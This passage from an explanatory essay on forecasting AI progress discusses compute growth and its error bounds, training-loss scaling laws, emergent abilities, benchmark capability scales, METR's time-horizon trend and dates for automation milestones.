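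Those sites can also be used to check extrapolated curves. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In November 2026 the record belonged to Colossus 2 in Memphis, with capacity equivalent to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit of measurement. At that rate, the record would reach about 6 million fourteen months later, in January 2028. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million by then, so the trend will have slowed unless a larger site opens.

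Unmet demand also protects the total against small shocks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the supply of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. As long as demand exceeds supply, a modest fall in demand will leave few chips idle.

Forecasts of spending can be very accurate over short periods. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected capital spending of $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and the actual figure was $156.1 billion. A forecast of no change from the previous quarter would have been 10% too low. But the quarter was already under way in February, so this is only weak evidence that forecasts for 2030 will be accurate.

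### How quickly errors build up

Other technologies provide a better test of long-range forecasts. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected the cost histories of 53 technologies. They picked past dates, forecast later costs using only the data from before each date, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

In one model, the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a technology that falls behind its earlier trend has no tendency to catch up.

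Suppose a forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and extends that average τ years ahead. Let σ be the volatility, meaning the standard deviation of the yearly changes. New shocks add σ² to the error variance each year, or σ²τ in all. The estimated average is also slightly wrong, with a variance of σ²/m, and the forecaster repeats this mistake in every one of the τ years, which adds σ²τ²/m. The total is

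error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

With σ = 0.3, ten past changes and a forecast five years ahead, the variance is 0.09 × (5 + 2.5) = 0.675, so the standard deviation is 0.82. Because the calculation uses logarithms, this corresponds to a factor of e^0.82, or about 2.3. Roughly two thirds of the time, the true value should lie between the forecast divided by 2.3 and the forecast multiplied by 2.3.

Solving the formula for τ shows how far ahead a forecast remains useful. With the same σ and m, the typical error reaches a factor of two after almost four years and a factor of ten after about twenty. The range of likely values widens until it is too wide for the decision the forecast was meant to inform, with no fixed limit like the one for weather.

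Farmer and Lafond report that the method worked well on their historical data. After rescaling, the errors for different technologies and lead times followed a single distribution. To get a good fit, though, they had to drop the assumption that each year's shock is independent of the last. Years of unusually fast improvement tend to follow one another, which makes long-range errors larger than the simple formula predicts. Some technologies also had lasting changes in trend, but these were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts overall. Experts did worse in at least one case. For several decades, they underestimated the cost of nuclear power in the United States by about a factor of three.

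*Wright's law* relates a technology's cost to the total number of units produced so far, rather than to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that it forecast costs only slightly better than a simple trend over time. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so using both adds little accuracy.

AI's record is much shorter and less steady than the worked example assumes. The computing power of chips sold per quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year after that. Treating these as four yearly changes gives a σ of about 0.43, and the formula then gives a typical error of more than a factor of four after five years. With so few data, this estimate is crude. Also, Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on costs, which tend to change gradually, whereas investors can cut their spending within months.

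### Limits that a trend line leaves out

Money is the clearest limit on growth in computing power. AI capital spending is nearly $1 trillion a year, and the largest cloud companies are increasing theirs by about 70% annually, according to a summary of an Epoch AI essay by clawdbytes (2026). If computing power per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, spending must grow 2.7-fold a year for total computing power to grow fourfold. At that rate, spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to reach about $19 trillion in 2030, well over a tenth of what the world economy now produces.

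The leading AI companies can increase their computing power faster than the industry as a whole for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together already used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If their share was 25% and their computing power grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would use all of it within three years.

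Forecasting when money will start to limit growth is harder. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Electricity may limit growth sooner in some places. The largest sites already draw nearly a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and a site with ten times the computing power would need ten times as much electricity unless chips became more efficient. Epoch AI still expects current trends to continue through 2030.

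A correct forecast of the world total can also miss large differences between countries, especially when export rules restrict who may buy the best chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. A forecast for China therefore needs assumptions about export policy that are mostly unnecessary in a forecast for the world.

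### When the starting figures are wrong

Forecasters may not even know how much compute is used to train current models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. For comparison, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

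Outside estimators had to revise their figures. In a LessWrong discussion under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov halved the estimate of the computing hardware behind Anthropic's Opus 4 models, whose initial training Nesov had put at 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Nesov also lowered a forecast for the company's next large model from 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, partly by assuming that Anthropic uses more precise arithmetic, which takes more hardware per operation. Nesov noted that Kaplan's statement covers "most" models, so the largest may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

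Estimates of training compute can be wrong even when the growth rate they imply is right. If outsiders had always overestimated compute by a factor of three, true compute would still have grown fivefold a year. But if the overestimate had grown from nothing to a factor of three over two years, true growth in that period would have been only 2.9-fold a year. Kaplan's disclosure does not show which case is closer to the truth.

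### What a good compute forecast is worth

The disclosure also gives reason to doubt that capability closely follows compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said compute tracks progress at the frontier less closely than outsiders expected, because much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes Kaplan's comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They predicted text almost equally well after their first stage of training, but later training left o3 far ahead on a broad index of capabilities.

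Better compute forecasts would therefore improve predictions of capabilities only a little. Suppose the typical error in compute after five years is a factor of 2.3, as in the worked example, and the range of three to six for algorithmic efficiency covers one standard deviation on either side of its middle. If the two errors are independent, effective compute is uncertain by a factor of about 6.8 either way. Perfect knowledge of future compute would reduce that factor only to 5.7.

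Compute forecasts are more useful for questions about compute itself, such as how much electricity data centres will need or how much money investors could lose. They also help to predict how widely people will be able to use AI's existing abilities. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, even if new models were no more capable. Chip totals alone can understate growth in the capacity to use AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

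Governments also use training compute to decide which models to regulate. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss some capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. The LessWrong user backslashN worried that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters would fail if smaller clusters could train dangerous models. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. If a model needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations and algorithms then became three times as efficient, matching that model would still take 10²⁶ operations.

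## Which gains in capability follow from scale, and which come as surprises?

A forecaster who knew exactly how much compute every AI company would use for training in 2028 could predict some things about the resulting models better than others. A model's average error in predicting text follows compute closely. Its average score over dozens of tests follows compute more loosely, and its score on any single task may not follow compute at all. Discoveries that people make with AI are even harder to predict.

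### Training loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its *loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives that token a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3, and one that always gives it 20% has a loss of 1.6.

When researchers train models of many sizes, the loss falls along a smooth curve. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula for it, which in simpler letters is

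L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Researchers fit the constants to their experiments. The term with N is the loss from having too small a model, and the term with D is the loss from having too little data. E is what *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) calls the irreducible loss. It remains however large the model becomes, because text is never fully predictable. After the words "my name is", even a perfect model could not reliably predict which name comes next.

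Training compute is proportional to N times D. With the best split between the two, the reducible loss (the loss above E) is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β). If α and β are both 0.3, this power is −0.15, so each tenfold increase in compute removes 29% of the remaining reducible loss.

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI's researchers fitted a scaling law to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without looking at its early results, they very accurately predicted the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code.

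This forecast was conditional on a known amount of compute and on OpenAI training its models by the same method, and it could not have predicted a better method.

Loss forecasts can also fail. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with more compute should increase parameters much faster than data. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate. By then, several companies had built models that were too large for the data they were trained on. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as how each team counted parameters and adjusted its training settings.

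Lourie, Cho and colleagues show how much those settings matter. They fitted the law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. The smooth curve describes well-tuned models, and a carelessly trained model can fall far above it.

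Forecasts also depend on the choice of formula. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that nearly all studies that leave out E find that loss falls with compute to the power of about −0.05. Such a curve may fit the available data well, but extended far enough it would approach zero loss, which is impossible because text is never fully predictable. Formulas with and without E therefore give different forecasts for models far larger than any in the data.

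### Averages over many tests

A model's loss is a poor guide to what it can do. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o3 showed that models with nearly equal loss after their first stage of training can differ greatly in ability. Forecasters therefore also use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Each benchmark is useful only for a short time, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near the maximum.

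In December 2025 Epoch AI, working with researchers at Google DeepMind, published a way to stitch benchmarks together into one long scale. It assumes that

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Each model has one capability number, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above that scores 73%, and a model three units above it scores 95%.

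Different tests can be put on one scale because some models have taken more than one of them. If model A took an easy test, model C took a hard one and model B took both, B's two scores show how much harder the second test is, so A and C can go on the same scale. Epoch AI fitted the whole scale at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It didn't use release dates or training compute, so any steady trend over time had to come from the scores.

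The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If the trend continues for three years, the low and high estimates will differ by 0.66 units, or about fourteen months of progress at the central rate. This range is narrow compared with the previous section's forecasts of effective compute, but it doesn't account for a change in the trend.

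The trend may already have changed once. Epoch AI checked what a forecaster would have predicted in September 2024, just before the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A straight line through the earlier data slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Epoch AI chose this date because it was the hardest for the method, so the small error is encouraging, but this is only one test covering one year.

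When Epoch AI fitted a trend line whose slope could change, the best fit showed progress speeding up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems, because the same procedure falsely detected acceleration an average of 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

A single overall capability score also leaves out differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall scores implied on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves recognising places in images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A company buying a programming assistant would learn more from the programming scores, even though the overall score is easier to forecast.

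### Why single tasks can jump

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) notes that abilities can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. The paper compares this to the weather, where single days vary much more than seasonal averages. Addition is a tiny part of what a model learns, so it can improve quickly with little effect on the total loss.

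Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of their examples is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but used about eight times as much compute, later beat chance, so the problem was a lack of scale rather than the design.

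*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues instead that many jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a task has 20 steps that must all be right, and a model gets each step right with probability p, with independent mistakes, it completes the task with probability p²⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
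|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

When a model's accuracy on each step of a long task rises from 70% to 80%, a researcher who scores only finished tasks sees almost no progress. When it rises from 90% to 99%, a similar increase, the model seems to acquire a new ability. A researcher who measured single steps could have predicted the jump.

Even then, the forecast would be imprecise. If the predicted accuracy per step is 95%, give or take one percentage point, the success rate on the whole task could be anywhere from 29% to 44%. The calculation also assumes that the model never corrects its own mistakes. A model that learns to do so can improve much faster than the table shows.

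When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored addition problems by the number of correct digits, the sudden jump became a gradual rise, Quanta Magazine reports. Other scientists replied that this did not fully explain away emergence. Wei and colleagues had already considered scoring an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur in tasks where the model only has to choose a category and errors cannot compound across steps. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved long before accuracy did, but they could not use this to predict the model size at which accuracy would start to rise.

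*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) examines the gap between loss and accuracy. On a multiple-choice test, a model is marked correct only if it gives the right answer a higher probability than every wrong one. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 25% to 35%. The model now answers correctly if the three wrong answers share the rest evenly, but not if one of them has 40%. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers too, and the loss on the right answer reveals little about them.

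### What later experiments settled

Some jumps in capability remain when the scoring method changes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size they trained hundreds of models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one.

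As the models grew, the share of runs that succeeded and the average accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Researchers usually train only one model at each size, so they see a jump when the run at one size fails and the run at the next size succeeds. In this experiment, the outcome of a single run was a matter of chance, much like the state of Lorenz's system at a late moment.

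Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a real language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset its final layers with 80 different seeds and trained it further on a mixture that included exam questions. Only some of the copies relearned how to answer in the multiple-choice format, but all the copies of a model three times as large did. Nobody has run such an experiment on the largest models, because training even one costs so much. For the same reason, a company can rarely average over many runs and has to accept what its single run produces.

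*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it improved suddenly, got worse, rose and fell, or showed no clear trend. The result also depended on the set-up. One common-sense test gave an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another that used more answer choices. The 39% figure therefore applies to one collection of fairly small models and may not hold for other models or set-ups.

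Other researchers have had more success. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple law relates training compute directly to benchmark accuracy. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a version with two fitted constants that works when a model scores above chance on the task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a small network trained to continue a model's accuracy curve from its earlier results. The network's forecasts on 66 tasks were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve.

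These findings are compatible with the irregular ones. Once a model has begun to succeed at a task, its past scores help predict its future scores. Before that, its scores are all close to chance, so they are almost no use for predicting when it will improve.

OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4 fit this account. OpenAI predicted the model's loss and how often it would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The predictions were accurate except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. The formula applied only to problems that every model could solve at least once in many attempts. On a different test, about judging decisions by their outcomes, models had been getting worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

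*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that continuous scoring smooths some jumps in performance but not others. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a poor choice of score can make steady progress look sudden, but they have not shown that a better score always makes progress predictable. Nobody has a general method for forecasting when a model will first score above chance on a task.

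### Particular discoveries

A forecast about a benchmark concerns a task that already exists. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of new scientific results using CUSP, a set of questions about 4,760 advances published in eight fields between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked six AI models whether each advance would happen by a given date, which method would achieve it, how one might go about it, and when it would appear. They scored the answers on advances published after each model's training data ended.

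The best model, GPT-5.4, picked the right method out of four in 79.2% of cases, where guessing would give 25%. When asked whether an advance would occur at all, it was right in 49.1% of cases. None of the six models exceeded 53% on this question, and answering "no" every time would have scored 57%.

The questions about method were easier because they stated that someone would succeed and included the right answer among the options. When the models had to propose a method themselves, GPT-5.4's proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to what the scientists had done. Identifying promising approaches is different from predicting which one will work and by when.

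The score of 49.1% probably makes the future look less predictable than it is. Many of the yes/no questions were altered versions of real findings, in which a small change of wording reversed the answer. GPT-5.4 scored only about 50% even on findings published before its training data ended, so the difficulty of forecasting cannot fully explain its poor result. In a smaller comparison on 100 advances in AI, volunteers given the same evidence as an older model, GPT-4o, answered 73% of the yes/no questions correctly, while the model answered 52.5% correctly. However, the volunteers answered after the events. They were told to skip any they recognised, but some may have remembered more than they realised.

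All six models tended to predict dates that were too late, by a median of six and a half months for GPT-5.4 and more than two years for GPT-4o. Part of this error may come from how Wu and colleagues selected events. Suppose ten advances will arrive one per year over the next ten years, and a forecaster knows this but not their order. The best guess for each is five and a half years from now. If someone checks after one year and looks only at the advance that has arrived, the guess will seem four and a half years too late, even though the forecaster made no mistake. A fair test would also have to include the advances that have not happened yet.

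### Famous problems in mathematics

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 show how badly a forecast from past frequencies can fail. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven problems. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. The years each problem had remained unsolved since the offer add up to about 160, so one solution in that time implies a chance of about 0.6% per problem per year.

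Based on this record, a forecaster would have thought it very unlikely that anyone would settle the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026. OpenAI's AI agents settled it in September by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time under a smooth outside force. Genewein and colleagues list this result alongside AI work on a conjecture about the advantages of quantum computers and on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem takes exponentially long to solve. OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Computer scientists had long used the hypothesis as a working assumption, so even someone who expected AI to settle it might have predicted the wrong answer.

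The old record came from a time when AI contributed almost nothing to research mathematics, so it was a poor guide to 2026. Epoch AI's capability trend would have been a better guide, since it implied that models would go on to solve harder problems. But it could not have been used to predict the Navier–Stokes result in particular, because the scale contains only benchmarks with known answers. To judge how well people foresaw these results, we would need the probabilities they had published for particular problems, including those that AI has still not solved.

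A claim about a whole group of problems is easier to get right than a claim about any one of them. Suppose there are 20 famous problems, and AI has a 10% chance of solving each one in the coming year. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that AI solves at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. They are probably not independent, because a single new system may be able to solve several. Suppose such a system has a 50% chance of appearing, that it would have an independent 20% chance of solving each problem, and that none would be solved without it. Each problem still has a 10% chance of being solved, but the chance of at least one solution drops to 49%, and several solutions in one year become more likely.

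### Who can use an average

Whether the more predictable claim is good enough depends on the decision. A foundation funding a hundred mathematicians could plan around the expected number of solutions, but a mathematician about to spend five years on one problem needs to know how likely that problem is to be solved.

Ganguli and colleagues argue that scaling laws make large models a safer investment, because an investor can expect a larger model to be better at most things. But a security team may need to know before training starts whether the next model will be able to break into computer networks. The team could not learn this from an accurate forecast of the model's loss or from its expected average score over 38 benchmarks. If existing models already succeed at parts of such an attack, the team can measure those parts and extrapolate. If they all fail completely, it has to keep testing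 the new model as it trains.

Even a good probability estimate for a single event may not be enough to guide a decision. Sarma and colleagues point out that decision-makers who know an event has a 20% chance of happening still don't know whether anything they do would change that chance. A security team, for example, would learn more from two forecasts, one for a model trained on material about hacking and one for a model trained without it.

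## Can the date of a capability threshold be forecast?

Planners often want a date more than a score. A government might ask when an AI agent will be able to do a year of a programmer's work. Forecasters usually answer by extending a measured trend until it passes the required level. They most often use the trend in *time horizon*, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has tracked since 2025.

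### How METR measures the time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures it. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it uses the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts as the task's length. It then gives an AI agent six attempts at each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, in which the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

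METR also reports the length at which the curve passes 80%, which is much shorter. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the gap at about two doublings, or a factor of four. With that gap, the fitted curve takes a simple form:

p = h / (h + t)

where h is the horizon and t is the length of the task. A model with a 12-hour horizon would complete 80% of 3-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

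These horizons are averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an employee who knows the code may need much less time.

### How the doubling time has changed

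METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR revised its tasks and increased their number from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026). It published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report by The Information, gives the current doubling time as about 3.6 months.

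| Published | Models included | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | original | 7 months |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | original | 5.4 months |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | revised | 4.3 months |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | original | 3.6 months |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | revised | 2.9 months |
| November 2026 | recent models | extended | 3.6 months |

Much of the difference between the first and last rows comes from leaving out the slower early years, so comparing them doesn't establish that progress has become twice as fast since 2025. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. With the revised tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper although the models were the same. The newest figure also shows slower progress than METR's January estimate for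 models since 2024.

For a given set of tasks, the doubling time is fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. As with estimates of training compute, an error that changes every model's horizon by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. The growth rate could be biased, however, if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

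Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easier range after 2023, so some of the fast growth in their time horizons in those years may be an artefact of the scale.

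### Why the horizon is getting harder to measure

METR can locate the point of 50% success only with tasks that the model often fails, and it is running out of them. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

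Faisal reports that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have a horizon of about one working week on the much longer tasks in the extended set. METR also added open-ended work that a computer cannot mark. One such task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article. So a single horizon can no longer describe how models perform even across METR's own tasks.

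### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gave a median forecast on 14 January 2026 of 24 hours for the longest measured horizon at the end of the year. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra added a little in case progress had sped up.

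Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Aigazine reported an earlier estimate of 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98. Cotra did not take the exact number literally, but found it more persuasive that the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours at the end of the year.

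The revision may have been too large. One working week is about 40 hours, the top of Cotra's January range and less than half the March guess. The comparison is rough because METR's tasks have changed since then and a few weeks of the year remain. But a forecaster who ignored Opus 4.6 might have ended the year closer to the measured figure than one who reacted to it.

### From a trend to a date

If the horizon doubles every D months, a model that now has horizon h will reach a required horizon H after

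D × log₂(H / h) months.

The table starts from the 12 hours of February 2026. A person works about 2,000 hours in a year.

| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 2.7 | 10 months | 19 months |
| 2,000 hours | 7.4 | 27 months | 52 months |
| 20,000 hours | 10.7 | 39 months | 75 months |

For the 2,000-hour threshold, the two growth rates give dates in spring 2028 and summer 2030. The gap between these dates widens with every further doubling, so an error in the growth rate shifts the forecast date more for more distant thresholds.

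At a given rate, an error in the starting point shifts every forecast date by the same amount. Moving the starting point from one end of the interval to the other, 5.3 to 66 hours, shifts the date for any threshold above the interval by 13 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds two doublings, which take 7 months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower.

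Raising the threshold tenfold makes the forecast date about 12 months later at the faster rate and 23 months later at the slower one. So the choice of threshold can matter almost as much as the trend, though less when progress is fast.

All this assumes a constant doubling time. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the model would reach 2,000 hours after 19 months and 20,000 after 24. The intervals would form a series like the one in Palmer's argument about weather forecasts, so even infinitely many doublings would take only 36 months. If each doubling took 10% longer instead, the model would reach 2,000 hours after 37 months and 20,000 after 64. These cases are hard to distinguish with only a few years of noisy data.

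In 2025, METR forecast with 80% confidence that a model with a one-month time horizon (167 working hours) would be released between mid-2028 and mid-2030. If the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued, the release could come as early as the beginning of 2027. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, two more doublings at the current rate would bring the horizon to about one month by around mid-2027, a year before the main range begins and a few months after the date from the faster trend.

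### What level does the milestone need?

People care about a 2,000-hour horizon mainly because of what a model with that horizon could do, but forecasters disagree about which horizon corresponds to which practical ability.

Cotra doubts that very long projects require equally long time horizons. Several people can't split the hour it takes to find one bug, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and projects that take years nearly always consist of smaller pieces. If AI agents could divide such projects perfectly, an 80-hour horizon might be enough for software projects of any size, and the table's 27 months would shrink to 10. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months.

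The required level could also be much higher than METR's tasks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons derived from benchmarks with data on AI's performance in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, real-work horizons were 33 times shorter at OpenAI and 41 times shorter at Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if real-work horizons grew as fast as METR's, they would reach any given level 18 months later than METR's at the faster rate and 35 months later at the slower rate. Naam argues that they grow more slowly, which would make the delay longer.

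Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolated from Epoch AI's capability scale. Critics have also objected that some real tasks may be impossible. If 15% of requests were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. By the formula above, its 80% horizon would then be a quarter as long, which would explain part of the gap but not a factor of 33.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses the *Automated Coder* as its main milestone. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged that they did not know which horizon this milestone required, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added a method based on a different measure, how much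 AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo assumed that the speed-up is 2 at present and will be 20 at the milestone, and that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months. That difference must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

The required level now matters less, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. But the starting value is hard to measure. A METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. The milestone is 33 months away if the starting value is 1.2, and 13 months away if it is 4.

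AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how a survey words the milestone. In a large 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology, but it seems unlikely that they would take 69 years to adopt machines that are better at everything. Many respondents probably did not have one consistent picture of the future in mind.

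Even when the definition is fixed, the question's wording can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. By comparison, the median forecast for when AI will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The surveys are now old, and they are better evidence about the effect of wording than about dates.

### Twenty months of revisions

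The AI Futures Project has published revisions to its forecasts more openly than most forecasters. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, and around 2030 by that November. The medians for more precisely defined milestones then moved earlier. In the table, a *Superhuman AI Researcher* is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

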